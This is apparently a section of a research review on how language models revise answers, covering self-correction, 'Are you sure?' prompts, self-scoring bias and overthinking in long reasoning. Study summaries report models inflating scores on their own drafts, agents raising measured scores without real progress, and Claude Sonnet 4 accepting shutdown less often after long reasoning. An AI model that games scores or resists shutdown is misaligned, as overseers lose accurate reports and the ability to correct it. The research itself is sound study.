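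Every item in these tests contained an error, so the tests can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The two versions also differ in more than whose error it is, because the model starts a fresh reply when the error is in the user's message but has to break off an answer already under way when the error is in its own text.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate one possible cause. Chat software labels each piece of text with a role that identifies its source as the user, a tool, the system's instructions or the model itself. The researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems per experiment on which the model had failed to correct it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's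 message, a calculator result or an entry in the system's memory.

They ran this with nine models in 12 combinations of model and task. In 10 of these, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong, and the best label added 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, the rate rose from 0% to 87% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.

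Making the claim stand out explains part of the extra copy's effect, and the role label explains more. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, putting the copy between tags that named no role raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and labelling it as system memory raised it to 70%. When the researchers gave the same model a general warning that its arithmetic might be wrong, it flagged none of the planted errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have learned to respond to claims from other sources but have had little practice in singling out and rejecting one of their own.

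This experiment measured whether a model named the error, not whether it reached the right answer. Models often recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the false claim, and changing the label did not significantly change final answers. In a separate test on problems it had solved correctly, however, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source. Planted errors can affect answers, but there is little evidence so far that relabelling them makes answers more accurate.

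Role labels also can't explain all of Tsui's results, because "Wait" helped without any change of label. Long reasoning seems to reduce both effects. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the error in all 57 trials, whatever the label, and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B showed no significant difference. But Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, still flagged errors 30 points more often under the memory label. Neither study tested a model released in 2026.

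### When a request to reconsider suggests the answer is wrong

Even a neutral question such as "Are you sure?" can imply that the answer is wrong. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues put 3,270 yes-or-no questions to several models and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy dropped for all of them. The last column below is calculated from the other three:

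| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 79% | 11% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 84% | 79% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 63% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 49% | 59% | 68% |

Llama changed most of its answers and was only slightly more likely to change a wrong one than a right one, so it responded to the question largely as it would to an instruction to switch. GPT-4o and o1-preview were more selective, but most of their first answers were right, so their accuracy still fell by about 5 points. When the researchers repeated the request over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the questions.

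Zhang and colleagues estimated which answer a model was leaning towards at each layer. In Llama 3 8B, the estimates after "Are you sure?" closely resembled those after "You are wrong." They also removed parts of the conversation one at a time and measured how this changed the probability of the model's final answer. When a model had abandoned a right answer, the request to reconsider was most often the part with the strongest influence.

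Repeating the original question after the request reduced the problem. GPT-4o changed 6% of its right answers instead of 11%, but Llama 3.1 8B still changed 53%. It worked better to train the models on at most ten examples of a model keeping its right answer. The trained models stopped changing right answers on the yes-or-no questions and still corrected some wrong ones. This suggests that the models had lost right answers largely because they tended to change answers when challenged.

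Revision also lowered performance on tasks in a simulated household. GPT-4o completed 35% of them at first and 14% after reviewing its attempts. In one task, a model had succeeded by carrying two pillows to a sofa one at a time. After reflecting, it tried to pick up both at once to save effort, which the simulation doesn't allow, and failed.

Liu and Meng's results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that newer models still differ in how well they withstand requests to revise. But Liu and Meng didn't compare a neutral request with one that implies a mistake, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's loss came from the request's wording.

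### Errors that make further errors more likely

Past errors can affect a model even when nobody asks it to reconsider them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

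To test whether the length of the conversation caused the decline, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost always right at turn 100 if their history contained no errors. The more errors the researchers put into the history, the more mistakes the models made.

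Larger models performed better in long conversations, but they were just as susceptible to past errors. Sinha and colleagues think this susceptibility arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Asking the models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation reduced it.

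With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were unaffected even when all their earlier answers were wrong, and their traces didn't refer back to those answers. Ignoring earlier answers may be easier in this task than in revision, where the model has to work on its earlier answer. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts still lead recent reasoning models to make errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt says explicitly that the draft is wrong. Noticing the error therefore isn't enough to escape its influence. Further training and cleaning up the prompt both helped, but neither made the models as accurate as they were without the draft. The influence of wrong drafts may also partly explain why deleting the faulty steps worked well for Tyen and colleagues.

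### Rising scores without better answers

In many loops, a model also scores its own drafts and uses the scores to decide which version to keep. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with independent measures of quality. They tested six models on translation, mathematics, and writing a text that contains given words. They measured bias as the average difference between the score a model gave its output and the score the output deserved. For most translations, a separate program estimated the deserved score by comparing the output with a reference translation.

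One of their examples is a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 reversed the meaning, translating it as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a human rater and GPT-4 both gave this −11. Two revisions changed the wording to "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" but left the meaning reversed. The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0.

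Over ten rounds, the bias grew in every kind of task. A human rater checked a sample of the Yoruba translations and found that GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, while the translations did not measurably improve. Larger models had less bias, and accurate outside feedback reduced it.

Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but their measure shows only that models overrate their own drafts. It doesn't compare those scores with the ones models give other people's work, so the models could simply be poor judges of any text. The loop itself probably adds to the growth, because it keeps a revision only if the model scores it higher. Even a judge that was right on average would accumulate versions it happened to overrate.

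Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar gap between scores and quality in essay writing. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers had a model revise 23 college application essays five times each, using comments and scores from a second copy of the same model. Human raters then judged the essays by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

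GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ratings. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the model's scores stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ratings, so the inflation came from taking part in the revision and not simply from using a model as the judge. The inflation was worse when the writer and the judge could see the same earlier drafts and comments. When one could see more of them than the other, the gap between the model's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant.

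GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller, and human ratings of its essays improved in later rounds. It is unclear whether models from 2026 overrate their own essays, but agents built on newer models still raise scores without making real progress. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a measured score. The score improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of attempts to optimise code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. These agents received feedback from running their code, so even revision guided by an outside score can go wrong if the score measures the wrong thing.

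### Repeating a mistake after explaining it

Models can also describe an error correctly and then make it again. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new question needed an intuitive but wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing question. The task is open-ended because many different questions could meet these rules.

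Each model produced four questions per session. It then explained why the invalid ones had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again. On average, 23% of the questions were valid at first and 44% after reflection. As in the early studies of revision, the models retried only their failures, so a second attempt with the same 23% chance of success would have raised the total to about 41% without any reflection. Simply trying again worked about as well as two of the three forms of written advice. Explaining the failure worked somewhat better on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models.

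Of the retries that failed, 85.4% broke the same kind of rule as before. Because some types of failure were very common, 74.7% would have matched even if the types had been distributed at random among the failed retries. Models therefore repeated a type of mistake about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and reflection did not make them less likely to repeat it. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that cover a pond. It wrote that it must not copy from the test and, incorrectly, that this riddle wasn't part of it. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

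Reasoning models had no advantage. The share of valid questions rose from 25% to 48% for o3 and from 25% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model. However, language models did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders.

In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a more specific diagnosis would prevent such repetition, using Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 100 questions about Wikipedia articles. After a wrong answer, the model had to assign its error to one of five categories, such as looking in the wrong paragraph or drawing a faulty conclusion, and write a rule for avoiding the error. The software stored the rule for the next attempt and blocked any output that didn't fit the required format.

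With ordinary written reflections, the model solved 50 of the questions. With the fixed form, it solved 38, gaining 11 questions and losing 23. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model decided that its answer was right but in the wrong format. In 58 cases, it repeated the same formatting diagnosis through every permitted attempt and didn't look for a mistake in its reasoning. Some of these diagnoses may have been justified, since the answer-checking program was strict about format. Zhou had also chosen 55 of the questions because the model had previously solved them with ordinary reflections, which may have favoured that method. Still, the repeated diagnosis is an example of the stored bad lessons that Tayal and colleagues warn about.

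A model's self-criticism is poor evidence that it judges well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six recent models guessed the age of a text's author, then were told the truth and asked to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. When the models judged the texts without other information, it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six.

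## How longer reasoning can lose a correct answer

A reasoning trace ends in only one answer, even if the model would have answered differently halfway through. To find out whether further reasoning replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, researchers have to determine what the model would have answered at earlier points in the trace.

### Prefix probing

The usual method is prefix probing. A model first writes a complete reasoning trace. The researcher cuts the trace at some point, keeps the part before the cut (the prefix), and adds a short text that makes the model stop reasoning and answer immediately. Checking the answers from many cut points gives a sequence such as wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, which shows when the answer first became right and whether it stayed right.

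Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used this method to distinguish two kinds of overthinking. Both occur when a model keeps reasoning after some prefix of its trace already gives the right answer. The overthinking is verbose if the model still ends with the right answer, because it only uses extra computation, and harmful if the model ends with a wrong one. The researchers cut each trace at its line breaks and also tried an empty prefix, to see what the model would answer without reasoning. After each prefix they inserted "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the beginning of a final answer, which the model had to complete.

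They tested five open models that reason about images, using six sets of questions that included science diagrams and mathematics problems with figures. They also tested two models on text-only questions from GPQA and AIME 2025. Some of the results were:

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | First correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D (diagrams) | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
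| VL-Rethinker, MathVista | 70.5% | 73.0% | 84.9% |
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The last column describes an oracle, an idealised procedure that is given the correct answer and stops each trace at the first prefix that produces it. Its accuracy is higher than that of the full traces by exactly the rate of harmful overthinking, because the two differ only where an earlier prefix was right and the final answer was wrong. For Qwen3 on GPQA, this happened in 22% of traces. Averaged over the image models, the oracle was almost 10 points more accurate than the full traces. It also used far less text. On AIME, Qwen3's first correct prefix averaged 30 lines, while its full traces averaged 373.

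Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify what went wrong in 4,842 harmful traces from the image models. For each trace, it compared the last correct prefix with the full trace and chose one of three causes: misreading the image, faulty logic or a calculation error. Misreading and faulty logic were the main causes, and calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any set of questions. One model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then concluded that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its total to five. Another correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched its answer to herring, although herring would increase according to its own explanation. The judging model had to choose one of the three causes even when a case was unclear, and it had no option for an early answer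 that was right by luck.

Caldarella and colleagues tried to prevent this harm by stopping the image models once their answer had stayed the same for five lines. The average trace shrank from 17 lines to 9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the reported rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. That rise is hard to explain, because a shortened trace has no prefixes that the full trace lacks and so can't contain more right answers. Yet accuracy and harmful overthinking, which together cover every trace that contains a right answer, add up to 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for the shortened ones. The loss of accuracy is easier to explain, because an answer can stay the same for five lines and still be wrong, and stopping there prevents the model from correcting it.

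A comparison of two of the models also suggests that shorter reasoning is only a partial remedy. DualMind-VLM, trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, produced half as much text as VL-Rethinker and was almost equally accurate. Its rate of harmful overthinking was still 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

### Lucky hits

The oracle chooses the best moment after seeing how every answer turned out, so it also benefits from luck. Suppose a model's reasoning makes no difference at all, and each of ten probes has an independent 30% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of traces contain a right answer somewhere. The last answer is wrong in 70% of traces, and in nearly all of those at least one of the nine earlier answers was right:

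0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁹) ≈ 0.67

By the definition above, 67% of these traces show harmful overthinking, and the oracle raises accuracy from 30% to 97%. But the model never became less likely to answer correctly.

Neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, so real probes are not independent and luck should matter less than in this example. Still, answers from single probes fluctuate. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their traces. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they counted about three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences. They recorded the model's most probable answer each time, so these flips came from changing where the trace was cut, not from random sampling. Lasting changes were less common, with Qwen3-4B's answer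 changing in only 32% of questions across four kinds of task.

Caldarella and colleagues' rates are open to this objection because they took only one answer per prefix. *ThinkBrake* (2025) has the same problem. It describes an oracle that could stop a small Qwen3 model after any sentence, which rescued 61% of the model's failures on AIME. Blind guessing can hardly explain these rescues, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model that hesitates between two plausible answers, one of them right, would produce the right one many times in a long trace.

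Caldarella and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with different random seeds, stopping phrases and answer-reading models. Questions that needed longer prefixes in one run tended to need longer prefixes in the others. This shows that the method ranks questions consistently, but it doesn't rule out luck, because lucky correct answers also come sooner on questions the model has a better chance of getting right.

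Their other argument is based on a comparison of answer formats. Among questions that a model got right at some point, 11% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the free-form ones ended in harmful overthinking. Random guessing would produce the opposite pattern, since it is much easier to guess one of a few options than a number. This is evidence against blind guessing, but the two groups contained different questions. If the free-form questions were harder or led to longer traces, the model would have had more opportunities to hesitate, and the researchers would have had more chances to observe a correct answer along the way.

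### Repeating the answer at every cut

A better test is to generate many answers at each cut and measure how often they are right. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six open models and 963 questions from mathematics, science and programming tests. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, for a total of 92,448 across the six models. The researchers cut each trace about every 256 tokens, generated 16 answers at each cut, and used the share that were right as the accuracy at that point.

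For each trace, they found the earliest point with the highest accuracy and calculated two quantities. The first is the share of reasoning tokens that came after this peak. The second is the fall in accuracy from the peak to the end of the trace. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 9.03 percentage points:

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy of full traces | Tokens after the peak | Fall from the peak |
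|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69% | 95% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13% | 67% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26% | 62% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA (science) | 37% | 63% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 36% | 72% | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

The 64.3% includes traces that never produced a correct answer. Their accuracy is zero throughout, so their earliest "peak" is at the beginning, and the calculation counts the whole trace as coming after the peak. Stopping these traces early would save computation but wouldn't preserve a correct answer, since there was none to lose.

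### Why waste and loss differ

The share of tokens after the peak was largest on MATH-500, where the models lost the least accuracy. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, this share had a weak negative correlation with the accuracy lost (−0.33).

The longer a model reasons after finding the right answer, the more tokens it wastes, but it loses the answer only if something in that extra reasoning changes it. Suppose a model finds the right answer after 2,000 tokens and spends another 8,000 confirming it. It has used 80% of its tokens after finding the answer, and its final answer is still correct. Another model finds the answer after 9,000 tokens and abandons it in the last 1,000. It has used only 10% of its tokens after finding the answer, but its final answer is wrong.

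Easy questions make the first pattern more likely, because the model finds the answer early and each check confirms it. They also limit how much accuracy can fall. Full traces on MATH-500 were right 95% of the time, so accuracy could hardly have fallen by more than 5 points on average.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the fall, however. Accuracy was similar on AIME and GPQA, but the fall was more than three times as large on GPQA. Most GPQA questions have four options, so a model that doesn't know the answer will often favour the right one by chance for a while. Caldarella and colleagues found the opposite difference between formats, which is another reason not to rely on their comparison. Guessing can't fully explain the fall either, since the fall was also large on LiveCodeBench, where the model has to write a working program.

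The best stopping point also varies between attempts by the same model at the same question. Guan and colleagues compared pairs of reasoning traces from such attempts. On average, the fall in accuracy differed by 10 points within a pair, and the share of tokens after accuracy peaked differed by 20 points.

### How much of the fall is real?

Sixteen answers per cut reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. If the true chance of a right answer is 50% at every cut, some cuts will still score 11 or 12 out of 16, and the peak will be one of those. Guan and colleagues measured this effect by repeating the calculation with fewer of their recorded answers. The average fall was 11.07 points with 4 answers per cut, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16.

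These four values lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a fall of about 7 points. This rough extrapolation suggests that luck in the sampled answers accounts for about 2 of the 9 points.

Another way to remove this luck is to choose the best point with one set of samples and score it with another. In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) restarted traces from many points, let the model reason to the end again, and looked for the points from which it succeeded most often. When they used the same eight continuations to choose and score the best points, the success rate from those points was 14.25 percentage points higher than from an average point. When they used four continuations to choose the points and the other four to score them, the advantage was 4.25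 percentage points. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because choosing with four continuations is also less reliable than choosing with eight. The experiment measured new reasoning rather than immediate answers, so its figures don't carry over to Guan and colleagues' results. Still, the peaks Guan and colleagues found would be more convincing if separate answers had confirmed them.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether chance could explain every fall in accuracy. They cut reasoning traces from five models at random points and generated eight answers at each cut. For each trace, they then found the best-fitting curve that never goes down, as if further reasoning never reduced accuracy. By simulating eight answers at each point on the curve, they calculated how large the apparent falls would be from chance alone. The observed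 falls were larger, so in at least some traces, further reasoning made a correct answer less likely.

Even without sampling luck, the loss of a correct answer in some traces would not show that reasoning less is better on average. For example, a model might switch back and forth between a right and a wrong answer and end on each half the time. In almost every trace, its current answer is right at some moment. An oracle that stops each trace at such a moment would score nearly 100%, while the full traces score 50% because about half of them lose the right answer by the end. But if the current answer is equally likely to be right or wrong at any given moment, stopping every trace at the same length still gives 50%.

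Guan and colleagues partly checked this by calculating how accurate the models would be if all 16 traces for a question stopped at the same number of tokens, using whichever number worked best for that question. Accuracy was about 76%, compared with 72% for full traces and 81% when each trace could stop at its own peak. More than half of the 9-point gap between full traces and individual peaks therefore depends on knowing where each trace peaked. The 76% also depends on hindsight, because they used the correct answers to choose the limits. Reasoning as a whole doubled the models' accuracy, from 36% to 72%.

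### Answers that the model states itself

Forced answers have another weakness. A model that has to answer in the middle of a calculation may guess, giving an answer it never settled on. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, avoided this by using only answers that models stated in their own traces. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems, and counted everything after the first stated answer as reflection. Another language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with about 94% of the markings they reviewed.

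More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Mistral's Magistral Small, for example, stated an answer about nine times per trace on MATH-500 but only four times on the harder AIME. This fits Guan and colleagues' finding that most of the reasoning on MATH-500 came after the peak and did little harm.

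Reflection rarely changed an answer, but average accuracy for all eight models was 1.5 to 3.5 points higher at the end of their traces than at their first stated answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, used 29% of its tokens after its first answer and improved from 81.2% to 84.7%. Accuracy rose in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The true gain may be a little smaller, because any errors in reading the first answer from a trace would make first-answer accuracy look lower than it was.

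These results are compatible with the losses that prefix probing finds, because on these problems more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The losses in Guan and colleagues' experiment were also smallest in mathematics, the only subject that Kang and colleagues tested.

Kang and colleagues investigated why models trained on traces full of reflection perform better, even though reflection does so little within a trace. They cut the same kind of training trace after its first, second and later stated answers, up to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on traces with six answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Almost all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from reflection afterwards. Training on more examples of successful correction did not make the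 models better at correcting themselves either. The researchers suggest that long traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it on its first attempt.

### Forcing a model to continue

In the experiments so far, the models ended their reasoning on their own. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to keep reasoning. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their software replaced the marker with the word "Wait". They repeated this many times with three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME problems.

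Accuracy first rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. The smallest model normally wrote 385 reasoning tokens on a GSM8K problem and was right 82.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and 70.3% at about 16,000.

In one example problem, a family adopts seven kittens, then one of its cats has three times as many and another has 12, for a total of 40. A model first left out the adopted kittens and got 33, then corrected its answer to 40. It ended with 40 when the researchers required at least 256 tokens of reasoning, but when they required 2,048, it wrote "I think I've spent enough time on this" and gave 33.

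Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by variance, meaning how widely a model's answers are spread when it answers the same question several times. They treat answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with standard deviation s around a centre, and the right answer lies at distance d from that centre. An answer scores more the closer it is to the right one, according to a second bell curve of width r. The average score is then

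1/√(2π(r² + s²)) × exp(−d²/(2(r² + s²)))

Increasing s changes this score in two opposite ways. The exponential part grows, because a wider spread reaches the right answer more often. Ghosal and colleagues call this the coverage effect. The fraction in front shrinks, because more of the answers land far away on either side, which they call dilution. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the score peaks when r² + s² = d². If the centre is already closer to the right answer than r, there is no such peak, and any extra spread lowers the score. With r = 1, the average scores are:

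| Spread of answers (s) | Centre far from the right answer (d = 3) | Centre close to it (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.323 |
| 2.8 | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

In the middle column, the score rises and then falls even though the centre of the model's answers never moves. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains from added reasoning an illusion, caused by randomness rather than better thinking. They supported this by measuring entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and increases as its answers spread out. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens.

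In the model, growing variance can produce such a curve, but the model assumes that reasoning never moves the centre towards the right answer, so it can't rule out real improvement. The early gain on GSM8K is also larger than random spreading would suggest. At 82.2% accuracy there are 4.6 right answers for every wrong one, so to raise accuracy, the first extra reasoning must have corrected wrong answers at more than 4.6 times the rate at which it spoilt right ones. Random changes could do this only if they mainly affected questions the AI had got wrong. Some of the rise was therefore probably genuine correction, as in the kitten problem, where the AI found its mistake.

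Variance is a more convincing explanation for the later decline, when entropy rose steeply and accuracy dropped, but the experiment doesn't show that the rise in entropy caused the drop in accuracy. A long series of inserted "Waits" may also suggest to the model that its answer is wrong, much as "Are you sure?" does in a conversation. At 16,000 tokens, the smallest model had reasoned about forty times as long as it would have on its own, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about traces that a model ends without intervention.

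## Which tasks and effort settings get worse with more thinking

To learn which questions are risky and how high to set the effort, researchers compare answers of different lengths or run the same tasks at several effort settings. They can't learn this by cutting up a single trace, though they can sometimes see that the model lost a correct answer along the way. When accuracy falls as reasoning grows, they call the pattern inverse scaling.

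### Simple questions with distracting details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to construct tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In their simplest task, which tests counting, each question begins with "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have, so the answer is always 2. Each question also has one to five distractors in between, either irrelevant statements containing numbers or snippets of Python code.

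The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They controlled it with a token budget and a phrase such as "think harder", or with OpenAI's effort settings. They also studied its natural variation by setting no budget, collecting five answers to each question and ranking them from the shortest reasoning trace to the longest. They then compared the average accuracy at each rank across all questions.

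| Model and distractors | Imposed length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, numbers | Falls from almost 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1, numbers | No comparable fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3, numbers | Stable | Falls slightly |
| Claude Opus 4, code | Falls from almost 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek-R1, code | No significant change | No significant change |
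| o3, code | Rises | Mixed |

In the traces that went wrong, models typically started with the distracting details, considered the simple answer and then went back to the details. They tried to use all the information in the question, which is sensible for most exam problems but led to wrong answers here.

Another version of the task imitates famous paradoxes. In one question, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance of containing two who share a birthday, and the model must give the number of rooms. The answer is 1. Models often compared the question to the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. When reasoning lengths were imposed, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate at longer lengths. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model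 focused more on the actual question.

### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

In the next task, which uses real data, the model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from factors such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. As its reasoning got longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which plausibly affect grades but predicted them less well in this data, and its errors increased.

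Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also became less accurate with longer reasoning when the length was set for them, while Qwen3-32B improved and several showed no clear trend. When the models chose their own reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini of these clearly got worse as it increased.

Worked examples largely prevented the decline. When Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 other students with their real grades to the question, all the models made smaller errors. Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study time no matter how long it reasoned. In their reasoning traces, models looked for the students most similar to the one in question and used their grades as a guide, which may explain why the examples helped.

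The third task consists of 200 logic puzzles from BBEH, in which the model combines clues to work out facts such as which position the designer is in. With natural lengths, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all less accurate in their longer traces, and DeepSeek-R1 declined the most. Results were less consistent with imposed lengths. Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, then recovered. Most changes in o3's accuracy were within the margin of error, but it improved on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues.

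The models probably had enough room to finish, since a direct solution to the largest puzzles takes about 6,400 tokens and the limit was 16,000. In the shortest traces, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tried one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made.

### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave models 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety. One set is about being shut down. In one example, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug this one, and the model says whether it is okay with that. As the models were made to reason longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1.

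Without a reasoning trace, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to continue. After a long trace, it often described some reluctance but questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated.

This is limited evidence that long reasoning makes models less safe. The researchers focused on this set because its trends were unusually clear, and most of the other sets had flat or irregular trends. Only Sonnet 4 consistently moved away from accepting shutdown, and its choices in a questionnaire don't show what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

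### Why long traces are more often wrong

A model's longer answers are usually less accurate because hard or confusing questions lead to longer reasoning. Comparing the accuracy of its long and short ordinary answers therefore can't show, on its own, that extra thinking causes errors. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) used 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning and found that the number of tokens per problem grew roughly exponentially with difficulty for nearly every model.

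Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right using about 1,000 tokens each, and 50 of 100 hard questions right using 8,000 tokens each. Its long answers are wrong ten times as often as its short ones. But the extra reasoning helped if the model would have gotten only 20 of the hard questions right with 1,000 tokens each.

Comparisons between models can also give a misleading impression of what more effort does. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercially available models as agents that operate a computer. Models that used more reasoning tokens completed fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70. But when the researchers raised each model's effort setting from low to high, five models improved significantly, four didn't change and one got worse.

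The natural-length experiments compare several answers to the same question, which controls for difficulty but not for differences between attempts. For example, a model that misreads a clue in a logic puzzle may run into a contradiction and then search for a long time. The early mistake causes both the long trace and the wrong answer. The longest traces in these experiments often contained this kind of search.

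Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding themselves when the model reasons longer. If average accuracy then falls by more than chance would explain, the instruction to reason longer caused the drop. The added tokens may not be the reason, because a phrase such as "ultrathink" may also suggest that a trivial question is hard. Prefix probing keeps both the question and the attempt the same, though it has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

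Gema and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% only with natural lengths, so part of the fall may come from attempts that had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task appeared with both methods, which makes it better evidence that longer reasoning did harm. On the logic puzzles, they concluded that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length, but early mistakes that lengthen the trace could produce the same pattern.

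### Higher effort on current models

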